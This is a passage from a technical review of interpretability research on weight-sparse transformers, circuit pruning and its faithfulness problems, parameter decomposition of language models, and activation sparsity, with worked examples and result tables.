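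They explained a third circuit only in outline. It tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

| Task | Parts explained | Total edges of those parts | Could someone trace it without the task's prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
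| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out | Unlikely |
| Type of a variable | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Perhaps not |

Each of these took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple. The other 17 tasks are probably harder to explain, and all 20 are easy compared with ordinary programming.

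### What single weights do

Hand-picked circuits are weak evidence about the rest of a network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward blocks instead and tried to describe when each one matters. They zeroed a weight, collected the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for recognising such places. A rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

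To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removed it only where the rule applied. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010, and keeping it only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover little. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of all positions and recovery was at least 75% in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It also had to hold up on ten new samples of text.

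By this test, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable description. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model trained by Drori, 1.5% for its dense counterpart, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another small dense model. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, roughly a quarter passed. Sparse training helps, and this measure does not depend on pruning or on a choice of task. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no short description, and the descriptions that do exist cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

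### Bridges to dense models

All of this concerns networks built to be sparse, but the models people use have dense weights. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse network as a companion to an existing dense one. Before every attention and feed-forward block, a pair of maps called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other. A four-layer model has eight blocks, and so $2^8 = 256$ possible mixtures of dense and sparse blocks. Each hybrid switches models only once, so training leaves out most of these mixtures.

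They tested the bridges on two tasks, using one four-layer dense model and two sparse companions. In the first, they shifted a sparse model's channel for quote type from "double" to "single" and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of predicting a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they shifted a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as `while True:`. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

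These early results come from two hand-picked channels in a very small model. Steering shows that the bridge finds directions that influence the dense model, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same circuit. A bridge is also structured like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so any translation error is a part of the dense model that the sparse circuit does not explain.

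### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal capability, both to train and to run. Much of this comes from the hardware. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models multiply matrices in solid blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size holds about 33 nonzero weights among 32,768, scattered unpredictably. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Code that skips the zeros has to use the slower circuits. Newer chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, two in every group of four, but this at most doubles the speed.

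Training also takes extra computation because the method needs gradients for the zero weights to decide which should become nonzero again. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) introduces GPU code that uses irregular zeros to speed up models with billions of parameters. But it compresses intermediate activations, so it doesn't remove the need for those gradients. Gao and colleagues think better software would help a great deal but that weight-sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones. They hope instead to build one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

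Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed doing so as an open problem in November 2026. More training does not easily solve it, since a longer run improved the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits bigger.

Later attempts to go further have mostly relaxed the sparsity or simplified the task. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained networks of 416 million weights, with 25% to 90% of them zero. At 75% zeros, about 104 million weights remain, which is past the limit, but these networks only had to predict the next step of short artificial proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. To test localisation, Sheng and Fu took a sparse network and deleted the nodes that belonged to the circuit for proofs combining several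 rules but not to the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs and largely survived on the simple ones, which supports localisation. However, the connections in the circuits of a dense and a 75% sparse network overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance, which is less encouraging for using sparse models to learn about dense ones.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse network the size of GPT-2 Small on ordinary English text, with 26.8 million nonzero weights. They compared it with a method that starts from the finished dense model and approximates each weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. Each column of $A$ and the corresponding row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. With the same number of nonzero weights, the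 two networks predicted text about equally well (a loss of 3.44 for the factorised model and 3.45 for the trained one). The factorisation needed 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training the sparse network.

The circuits differed more. On two tasks, comparing numbers and choosing a pronoun, the methods did about equally well. On IOI and on completing a function's documentation, the circuits found in the trained sparse network failed the necessity test that the Python circuits had passed, because deleting them did almost no harm and sometimes improved the score. The comparison puts sparse training at a disadvantage, because only about 68% of the weights were zero, the activations had no limit, and the training run was less than a tenth as long as the Python corpus. Yan and colleagues also tried the factorisation on a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion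 parameters, but they replaced only one matrix.

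## Are the circuits found in weight-sparse networks the ones the networks use?

The circuits are often not the ones the networks use, at least when researchers find them by pruning for low task loss. Gao and colleagues' pruning method searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task, and the experiments on random networks showed that such a search can produce a solution the original network never used. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that this also happens in trained sparse networks.

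### Circuits that look convincing

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple English stories. One is dense, with 128 channels and 1.4 million weights. The other three are sparse, with 1,024 to 4,096 channels and 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. Drori compared their circuits on three tasks. The pronoun task is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". The simplified IOI task is to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The third task is to choose between a full stop and a question mark. As described earlier, the sparse networks mostly had smaller circuits than the dense one.

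The circuits also look interpretable. In the one for question marks, an attention head gives more weight to earlier tokens, and one of its value channels is positive on question words such as "do" and negative on pronouns such as "you". The channel's output is therefore positive for a question and negative for a statement. For example, if the earlier word gets 60% of the attention and the later one 40%, with values of +1 for "do" and −1 for "you", then "do you" gives +0.2 and "you do" gives −0.2.

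These readings describe the pruned network, however. When Drori compared them with the full network, they often didn't match.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, the network had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with another "when". Ordinary text would not teach a network to do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, which means a probability of about 95% for the target word. The original pronoun task takes around 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

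The real task needs fewer nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. The nonsense circuit may also contain something real, since the network has to tell male names from female ones anyway, and perhaps only the link from gender to "is" and "when" is new. Choosing 30 nodes out of 10,000 gives about 291 bits of freedom, as calculated earlier, which may well be enough to create that link. So a small circuit with a low task loss doesn't even show that the full network can do the task.

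### Parts that change when the rest is gone

In one of Drori's circuits for the real pronoun task, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full network, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but the circuit contains no query or key nodes, so every token gets the same score and softmax spreads the attention evenly. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. With seven tokens and a value of −7 on "leo", the head outputs an average of −1, which is enough to favour "he".

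According to Drori, the full network could not have used this shortcut. This is probably because the head has other value channels that respond to other words, and an even average would mix them together. The circuit leaves out the step of finding the name, an important part of what the network does.

Single nodes can change their meaning too. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | Activation in the pruned network | Activation in the full network |
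|---|---|---|
| Node 1651, layer 0 (IOI) | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output 244, layer 1 (IOI) | Positive if the first name is female, negative if it is male | At the last token, unrelated to the first name |
| Feed-forward output 1455, layer 1 (question marks) | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | At the last token, unrelated to whether the sentence is a question |

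The change in node 1651 may be fairly harmless. Suppose it outputs 2 on male names and 0 on female ones, and pruning removes an input that adds 2 on every name. The outputs become 0 and −2, but the difference between male and female names stays the same, so later layers can still use it. A constant shift can't explain the other two nodes, because their activations at the last token in the full network don't contain the information that the circuit supposedly gets from them.

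### The wrong rule for pronouns

The clearest failure concerns prompts that the pruning never used. For the IOI task, Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people have opposite genders. Two rules work equally well on such prompts. One is to use the gender of the first name, and the other is to use the opposite of the gender of the second name. They differ when both people have the same gender:

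| Prompt | Right answer | Gender of first name | Opposite of second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, peter urged | him | him | her |

The full network with 3,072 channels assigns the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori pruned this network 100 times, changing the random starting mask and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits assigned the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they had the wrong rule. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that behaved quite differently on those prompts.

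The network's own drop from 0.89 to 0.81 is consistent with a milder interpretation. The network might contain both rules, with the first-name rule stronger, and pruning might sometimes keep the weaker rule and remove the stronger one. Even so, a researcher who relied on such a circuit would predict the wrong pronoun almost every time the two people had the same gender.

Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would rule out the second rule. That only works if the researcher thinks of the alternative beforehand, which is easy with two names and two pronouns but much harder with complicated behaviours.

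### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Drori found one way a few nodes can appear to do the work of many. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores for the next token, a normalisation layer divides the stream by a measure of its size. Pruning removes most of what the network writes to the stream, which makes the stream smaller, so the layer divides by a smaller number and scales up whatever is left.

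Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 to the gap between the scores for "he" and "she", and the rest of the stream is large enough that the normalisation layer leaves this gap unchanged. The full network has a gap of 1, which gives "he" a probability of 73% if these are the only two options. If we keep only one of the ten nodes and remove most of the other activity, so that the stream is 20 times smaller, the remaining gap of 0.1 becomes 2 after normalisation. The one node then gives "he" a probability of 88%, which is higher than all ten gave it in the full network.

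To close this loophole, Drori ran the full network on the same prompts, saved the numbers its normalisation layers divided by, and used them in the pruned network. In the example, the gap would stay at 0.1 and "he" would get a probability of only 52%. With these numbers frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given task loss, as expected.

But freezing didn't reliably produce more faithful circuits. In the network with 3,072 channels, the IOI circuits did better on same-gender prompts than before, but in the one with 1,024 channels they did worse, which surprised Drori. Luck may have played a part. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each network and task and used them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice could push all the runs towards the same bad circuit. Drori still thinks freezing is the right thing to do, even though it isn't enough.

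### How far the criticism reaches

Gao and colleagues replace each removed node with its average activation, while Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post, apparently from Gao's team, says that zeros generally gave larger circuits in their experiments and calls the evidence about changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp".

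Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits were "by no means maximally faithful". They argued that replacing nodes with averages should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. The replacement can push activations outside their normal range, but this should reduce performance much more often than improve it. That argument is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches through many combinations and keeps the ones with the lowest loss, so it can pick out the rare cases where an abnormal activation helps. Drori's results suggest that such cases aren't hard to find, at least when nodes are replaced with zeros instead of averages.

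The loophole in the normalisation layer may also affect the original circuits. The networks of Gao and colleagues use similar normalisation, and their method fits an extra scale and shift to the pruned network's output scores. That scale can amplify a weak signal even if the normalisation is frozen.

However, some of their evidence comes from the unpruned network, which avoids these problems. They correctly predicted from their account of bracket counting that the full network would fail on long nested lists. They also tested the claim that the head's query in the string circuit is practically constant. Fixing the query at one value throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147, so the constant query preserves most of the head's effect.

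A low task loss and the necessity test are the only evidence for the 17 circuits they didn't explain by hand. Those circuits also count towards the sixteenfold difference in size between sparse and dense networks. That figure compares the smallest working circuits the search could find in each kind of network, and the mechanisms the networks actually use may be larger. The abstract for the paper's presentation at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still says the work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor".

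Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Training determines which connections exist, and pruning is only one way to look for circuits among them. A better pruning method might still find smaller circuits in sparse networks than in dense ones, but the current comparison doesn't show that it would.

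### Stricter ways to prune

Developing a better method requires a measure of faithfulness, and simple measures can mislead. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was removed, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on nearly every input and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes act much like a constant, mostly keeping activations in their normal range. If so, leaving them out of the explanation may be fine.

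In the comments, a researcher who works on splitting weights into components suggested pruning with the random or adversarial ablations described earlier. A circuit that works only when all the other nodes are removed would fail, because adversarial ablation can leave some of them in place. The method would also remove the need to freeze the normalisation layers, because if a circuit depends on the stream being small, adversarial ablation can restore enough activity to make the stream large again.

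The commenter's group makes the adversary use one combination for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't tailor the combination to each prompt and break accurate circuits by exploiting noise.

Causal scrubbing, an older and stricter test, requires that performance stay the same after two kinds of replacement. The first swaps activations of a node that mean the same thing according to the explanation. The second gives a node that the explanation counts as irrelevant any value it has on other text. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass, and in early experiments even the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than the test that replaces nodes with their averages.

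A more modest change is to reward a circuit for copying the full network's predictions, including its mistakes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{\text{circuit}})+\text{task loss}\bigr)+\lambda\,(\text{penalty on nodes kept}),$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{circuit}}$ are the output probabilities of the full network and the circuit. The KL term would penalise the nonsense circuit heavily, because the full network would hardly ever predict "when" after "when rita went to the woods,". It wouldn't necessarily rule out the wrong pronoun rule, because both rules can give the same probabilities on opposite-gender prompts. Matching outputs also leaves open how the circuit computes them.

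The way ties are broken can also make circuits from different networks look more similar than they are. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in the circuits of a dense network and a 75% sparse one. The overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule, but it fell sharply when they broke ties at random. If most heads have the same score and the rule always takes the lowest-numbered ones, two networks will seem to share heads even if they work differently.

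### Removing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of single weights, described in the previous section, avoids most of these problems because it removes one weight at a time instead of pruning for a task. It doesn't remove a large set of nodes whose effects might cancel, and the rest of the network keeps the residual stream close to its normal size.

A search over 100 candidate rules for when a weight matters can produce a good score by luck, so the study tests each rule on text that the language model writing the rules hasn't seen. A rule that applies at random to half of all positions would recover about half of the weight's effect, well short of the required 75%. The study also repeated the test on ten separate samples of text. The weights accounted for about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse networks and 47% in the dense Pythia-70m, with the rest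 coming from the choice of text.

This check changes the results substantially. An earlier abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave shares of 17% to 35% for sparse networks and 5% to 9% for dense ones. In the stricter results reported above, the shares are roughly half as large for sparse networks and almost zero for dense ones.

The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Across four language models, the share of weights that passed varied by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four networks stayed the same. The information the rules can use matters too. For example, one weight in Gao's network makes a closing quote less likely while a string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect. When rules could also use the previous eight tokens,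 the score rose to 0.83. Other weights may fail because they depend on meaning or on something much earlier in the text, which rules written as short pieces of code can't easily capture.

Looking at single weights can show that a neuron does more than its label suggests. One neuron in Drori's sparse network is most active on words such as "whispered" and "announced", so a researcher would probably call it a detector of speech verbs. Of its 86 incoming weights, the 20 with the strongest effects include six that respond to speech verbs, three that lower its activation on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven that respond to commas and full stops. Some of these descriptions of weights are weak. The one for a weight that responds to "would" and "could" recovers only 27% of the weight's effect.

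These rules don't show which weights work together, and removing weights one at a time can miss redundancy. So even with a good rule for every weight, researchers would still have to work out how the weights combine into a circuit.

The method provides some independent support for the string circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran Gao's unpruned network on public Python code and looked at the circuit's two neurons. One fires on double quotes and the other on single quotes, as the circuit requires.

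## Can a dense network's weights be split into parts that are rarely used?

Parameter decomposition looks for groups of weights that work together. It writes each weight matrix of a trained network as a sum of simple matrices, called components, and tries to choose them so that only a few matter for any one token. The network's weights stay dense, unlike those in the sparse networks of Gao and colleagues, and the sparsity is in how few components each token uses.

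In most versions, each component is a rank-one matrix, a column vector $u$ times a row vector $v^\top$. Its output is $u$ scaled by the dot product of $v$ and the incoming activations, so the component contributes nothing on tokens where the activations are perpendicular to $v$.

### Splitting a small matrix

The triangle from the first section stores Hebrew text, chess notation and DNA sequences in two dimensions. As a matrix with one column per feature, it is

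$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank two, because any two columns determine the third. The standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, singular value decomposition, therefore gives only two, and here they can be the two rows. Hebrew text needs only the first row, but chess and DNA each need both. Splitting by columns instead gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}(1\;\,0\;\,0)+\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.87\end{pmatrix}(0\;\,1\;\,0)+\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.87\end{pmatrix}(0\;\,0\;\,1),$$

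and now each kind of text needs exactly one component. With superposition, a decomposition may therefore need more components than the rank of the matrix.

The network reads the features back with $W^\top$, which splits in the same way. On Hebrew text the chess and DNA components each output −0.5, but the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so removing or halving these two components would not change the result. So whether a component matters depends on what later steps do with its output.

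### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach and tested it on a similar network with five features in two dimensions. The method found the five columns, and their directions were almost exactly right, but they were about 11% too short. It estimated each component's importance from gradients, kept the highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the network's output. This attribution-based method had serious practical problems. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, the results depended on guessing in advance how many components an input needs, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

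*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) limited each component to rank one and to a single matrix. A tiny network for each component predicted how important that component was, and training tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant components. This worked on harder toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the method to transformers and found components for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2.

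In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They found that random ablation was too weak a test at this scale, because an adversary could still find combinations that made the predictions worse than random ones. They therefore added adversarial ablation to the training, which repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on some text and record its activations and predictions.
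2. Feed the activations to a second network, which predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every component $c$ at every token.
3. Multiply each component by $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ is between 0 and 1. One run uses random values of $r_c$ and another uses values that an adversary picks to do the most damage.
4. Run the network with these altered weights and measure how much its predictions change, as a KL divergence.
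5. Adjust the components and the importance network to reduce this change, while penalising high importances.

A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. At an importance of 0, its strength can be anywhere from zero to full, and at 0.2, it can't fall below a fifth of full strength. The components also have to add up to the original matrix, so whatever they miss goes into a remainder. The remainder always has an importance of 0, and a separate penalty keeps it small.

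Step 3 prevents the decomposition from becoming a lookup table, in which a separate component for each text reproduces the right predictions on that text alone. With random or adversarial ablation, many components for other texts would stay partly switched on and spoil the predictions.

The penalty on importances also has to discourage components that do two unrelated jobs. For each component, Bushnaq and colleagues add up $g_c^{\,p}$ over all tokens in a batch to get $s_c$, and penalise

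$$\sum_c \left[s_c+\tfrac12\, s_c\log_2(1+s_c)\right].$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the sum behave increasingly like a count. Suppose two jobs each come up on 250 tokens, with no tokens in common. One component that does both jobs has $s_c=500$ and a penalty of 2,742. Two components with $s_c=250$ each have a total penalty of 2,493, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty. The first term alone would not favor splitting, because it totals 500 in both cases.

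### Two hundred components per token

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices hold 28 million of these, and the token embeddings hold the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues split the matrices into 38,912 components, of which 9,972 are used. The average token uses 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%. Each component contains at most 3,840 numbers, so the average token uses fewer than 800,000 numbers, compared with the 28 million weights in the matrices.

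The components in use contain at most 38 million numbers altogether, so they aren't much larger than the original weights. The number in use also doesn't seem to grow when more components are available. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently, when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original number.

How well the components reproduce the model depends on which ones are running:

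| What is running | Loss | Share of pretraining that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components ablated at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means the typical probability of the right token falls by about a fifth. The original model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training, so much of what it learned in the other 88% is missing when only the important components run. As described earlier, a persistent adversary can also change the predictions drastically, so some components labelled unimportant do matter in combination.

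The decomposition can show that a behaviour is localised even when it looks spread out. In the second attention layer, several heads attend to recent tokens, and one query component and one key component, each spanning all the heads, are responsible for most of this. Removing their interaction destroys this attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. But these two components are not rarely used, since they matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

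### Six components or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues fitted a new set of importances to this prompt alone. When they required only that the kept components give the right answer, they found a six-component circuit that gives "her" a probability of 0.895. One path carries the information "female" from "princess" to "lost". The other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

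This neat explanation leaves out most of the computation. If an adversary can restore some of the other components, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. A search that includes the adversary finds a circuit of 150 components, but the adversary can still lower the probability to 0.443. At 205 components per token, the three tokens would use about 615, so the 150-component circuit is roughly a quarter of everything active on the prompt.

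The circuit for "The prince lost" has 160 components, including 95 of the princess circuit's 150 at the same positions. Another circuit for this prompt has only six components. Running the princess prompt with only those six gives "his", which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

Drori found the same weakness in circuits from weight-sparse networks. A second case study by Bushnaq's team shows the problem clearly. The model closes an angle bracket with a probability of 0.547, using a circuit of 158 components. In the full model, removing the components through which one attention layer writes its output at the last token cuts this probability to 0.015. But when everything outside the circuit is off, removing them leaves the probability at about 1, so they would look unnecessary under the usual test.

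Even the larger circuits are only partly explained. The researchers traced the strongest paths using gradients, which estimate how much one component affects another on this prompt. A gradient doesn't show how that effect would change with a different input, so the nonlinear steps between components remain unexplained.

Their attempt to edit the model also had mixed results. They changed the write direction of one component that responds to the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a small adapter trained on 947 examples did better, with fewer side effects. An adapter trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers had also picked this task because a few components seemed to handle it exclusively.

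### Decomposing one subject at a time

It may not be necessary to split up the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the components that matter on chosen inputs and leave the rest of the weights as a remainder. During training they ablate the remainder on the chosen inputs but keep it fully on for ordinary text. The components therefore have to handle the chosen inputs without disturbing the model's behavior on other text.

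In the same four-layer model, finding 1,638 components that process CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A network with only these components stays fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence is at least 2 on every other language tested.

This shows that the components are fairly sufficient for CSS, but many also matter on other text, so deleting all 1,638 would harm predictions there too. A few are much more specific. For example, removing one that matters for indentation in CSS but not in Python harms predictions on CSS and leaves those on other languages practically unchanged.

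A stronger test used a 12-layer model. Python programmers usually import the library `numpy` under the short name `np` and `pandas` under `pd`. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 components for these two completions and swapped the write directions within two pairs. The model then completed `numpy` with `pd` and `pandas` with `np`, and its predictions on most other text barely changed. The components had not been trained to keep working after such a swap, but the researchers tried only these two pairs. Two memorised phrases are also easier to isolate than, for example, everything a model knows about biology.

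The components found for these phrases in the four-layer model were also largely stable across two random seeds, but full decompositions of that model agree less well. When each component from one run is matched with the most similar one from another, the average cosine similarity is 0.48 for the write directions and 0.51 for the read directions, where 1 would mean identical. So some components may depend on the run. Redundancy is another unsolved problem, because if two mechanisms do the same job, the decomposition may find only one.

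### Two cheaper decompositions

Two later methods scale to larger models by training on the output of one matrix instead of the model's final predictions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) replaces the importance network with a sparse dictionary of the model's activations. Each latent switches one weight component on or off. The method trains the latents to reconstruct the activations and the active components to reconstruct the matrix's output.

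Cao and colleagues compared their method with adversarial decomposition on one matrix each from GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, with an average of 32 active components. They showed a language model four texts that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out, which guessing would do 20% of the time. Their method scored 68%, 62% and 57% on the three models, and adversarial decomposition scored 37%, 20% and 22%. They also removed components from Qwen to change one feature. With their method, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components, compared with 0.9 times for adversarial decomposition.

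Part of the gap may come from tuning, since the adversarial method is sensitive to several settings and did much better when its developers ran it on their own small model. However, Yan and colleagues also found that the method reproduced a GPT-2 matrix poorly when trained on the final predictions.

The more serious objection is that Cao and colleagues no longer require the components to add up to the original weights or to survive arbitrary ablations, because those requirements gave mixed or worse scores in their tests. A set of components can respond to coherent topics and still compute the output differently from the network, and an odd-one-out test would not detect the difference. They do have some direct evidence from GPT-2, where removing one query component and one key component from the original weights of a head known to help with IOI strongly weakened the expected attention pattern.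 That decomposition used 442,368 components, 11 times as many as Bushnaq and colleagues started with, for a network about three times the size.

The factorisation of Yan and colleagues, described earlier as an alternative to sparse training, makes the connections sparse. Each unit has few connections but runs on every token, so none of the units is rarely used.

On one GPT-2 matrix, the factorisation reached a low error with a few thousand tokens, while the other methods needed about a million. Its circuits also had fewer connections at the same level of performance. To check whether factorising alone explained the smaller circuits, Yan and colleagues tried two exact factorisations with dense factors. Both needed more connections, so the zeros in the sparse factors do help make the circuits smaller.

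Errors add up when the method replaces every matrix in GPT-2. The loss was 3.90 at first, and retraining the nonzero values lowered it to the 3.44 mentioned earlier. The retrained factors no longer simply describe the original weights. The units in a feed-forward block also interact through the activation function, so explaining each one separately may not be enough.

| | Bushnaq and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
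|---|---|---|---|
| What is sparse | Components that matter on a token | Components switched on for a token | Connections of each unit |
| What selects the components | Importance network | Dictionary of activations | Nothing; all units run |
| Do they add up to the original weights? | Yes, with a remainder | Not required | Approximately |
| Largest test | All matrices of a 67-million-weight model | One matrix of an 8-billion-weight model | One matrix of a 27-billion-weight model |

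### A network to explain the network

The importance network in the adversarial method is a transformer with eight layers and 2,048 channels, which implies about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as that model did. Training the importance network therefore took roughly twice as much compute as the original training, not counting the runs with ablated weights.

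For a single prompt, researchers don't need to understand this second network. They can fit the importances directly, as in the princess example, and check them by ablation. Understanding the network matters more for general claims, such as "this component closes brackets", because these rely on it to find where the component matters. Researchers can check those places by ablation too, but the decomposition doesn't explain why the component matters there and not elsewhere.

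In the earlier stochastic method, a component's importance depended on one number, its own activation, so anyone could plot the rule. The newer network takes the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position, including those of later tokens. This is probably justified, since a component that acts on "princess" may matter only because a pronoun follows, but it makes the rule much harder to state.

Naming 205 of 9,972 components takes about 1,440 bits per token by the formula used earlier. A simple rule that predicted these components from the text would make the explanation far shorter. The only rule that now covers the whole model is the 540-million-weight network.

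## Do neurons that fire rarely each stand for one thing?

A neuron that fires rarely doesn't necessarily stand for one thing. Ordinary language models already rely on a small share of their neurons at any moment, but many of those neurons still have several unrelated meanings. Capping the number of neurons that can fire at once seems to do more to give each one a single meaning, though the best evidence comes from one small network trained on children's stories.

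One advantage of neurons over weight components is that researchers can tell which neurons are in use on a token without training a second network to predict it, because the original network already computes every neuron's activation.

### Four ways to quieten neurons

The input to a layer's activation function is a vector $u$ with one entry per neuron. ReLU zeroes the negative entries but puts no limit on how many neurons can be active.

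An L1 penalty works through training. It adds the average size of the activations $a_i$ to the loss, so that training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i| ,$$

averaged over tokens and layers. Shrinking an activation from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by as much as shrinking one from 5.1 to 5, so with ReLU, weak activations tend to disappear completely. A network could also cheat by halving its activations and doubling the weights that read them, which would silence nothing. The usual training penalty on large weights discourages this.

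A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each entry of $u$ by its softmax value, computed over the layer, so large entries suppress small ones. Top-k selection keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero.

| Method | Output of neuron $i$ | Result for $u=(4,\,1,\,3,\,-2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,u_i)$ | (4, 1, 3, 0) |
| SoLU | $u_i\,e^{u_i}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$ | (2.82, 0.04, 0.78, −0.003) |
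| ReLU, then top 2 | $\max(0,u_i)$ if it is one of the two largest, otherwise 0 | (4, 0, 3, 0) |

SoLU leaves the second neuron slightly active, while top-k switches it off. This small difference turns out to matter a lot.

### Most neurons are already quiet

Neurons in modern models rarely output exactly zero, but many of their activations are small enough to ignore. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* measures how many. The method keeps just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen share of the total and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the share is 90%, it keeps the first two and zeroes 60% of the neurons. The study then measures the highest percentage of neurons that can be zeroed while the model keeps 99% of its accuracy.

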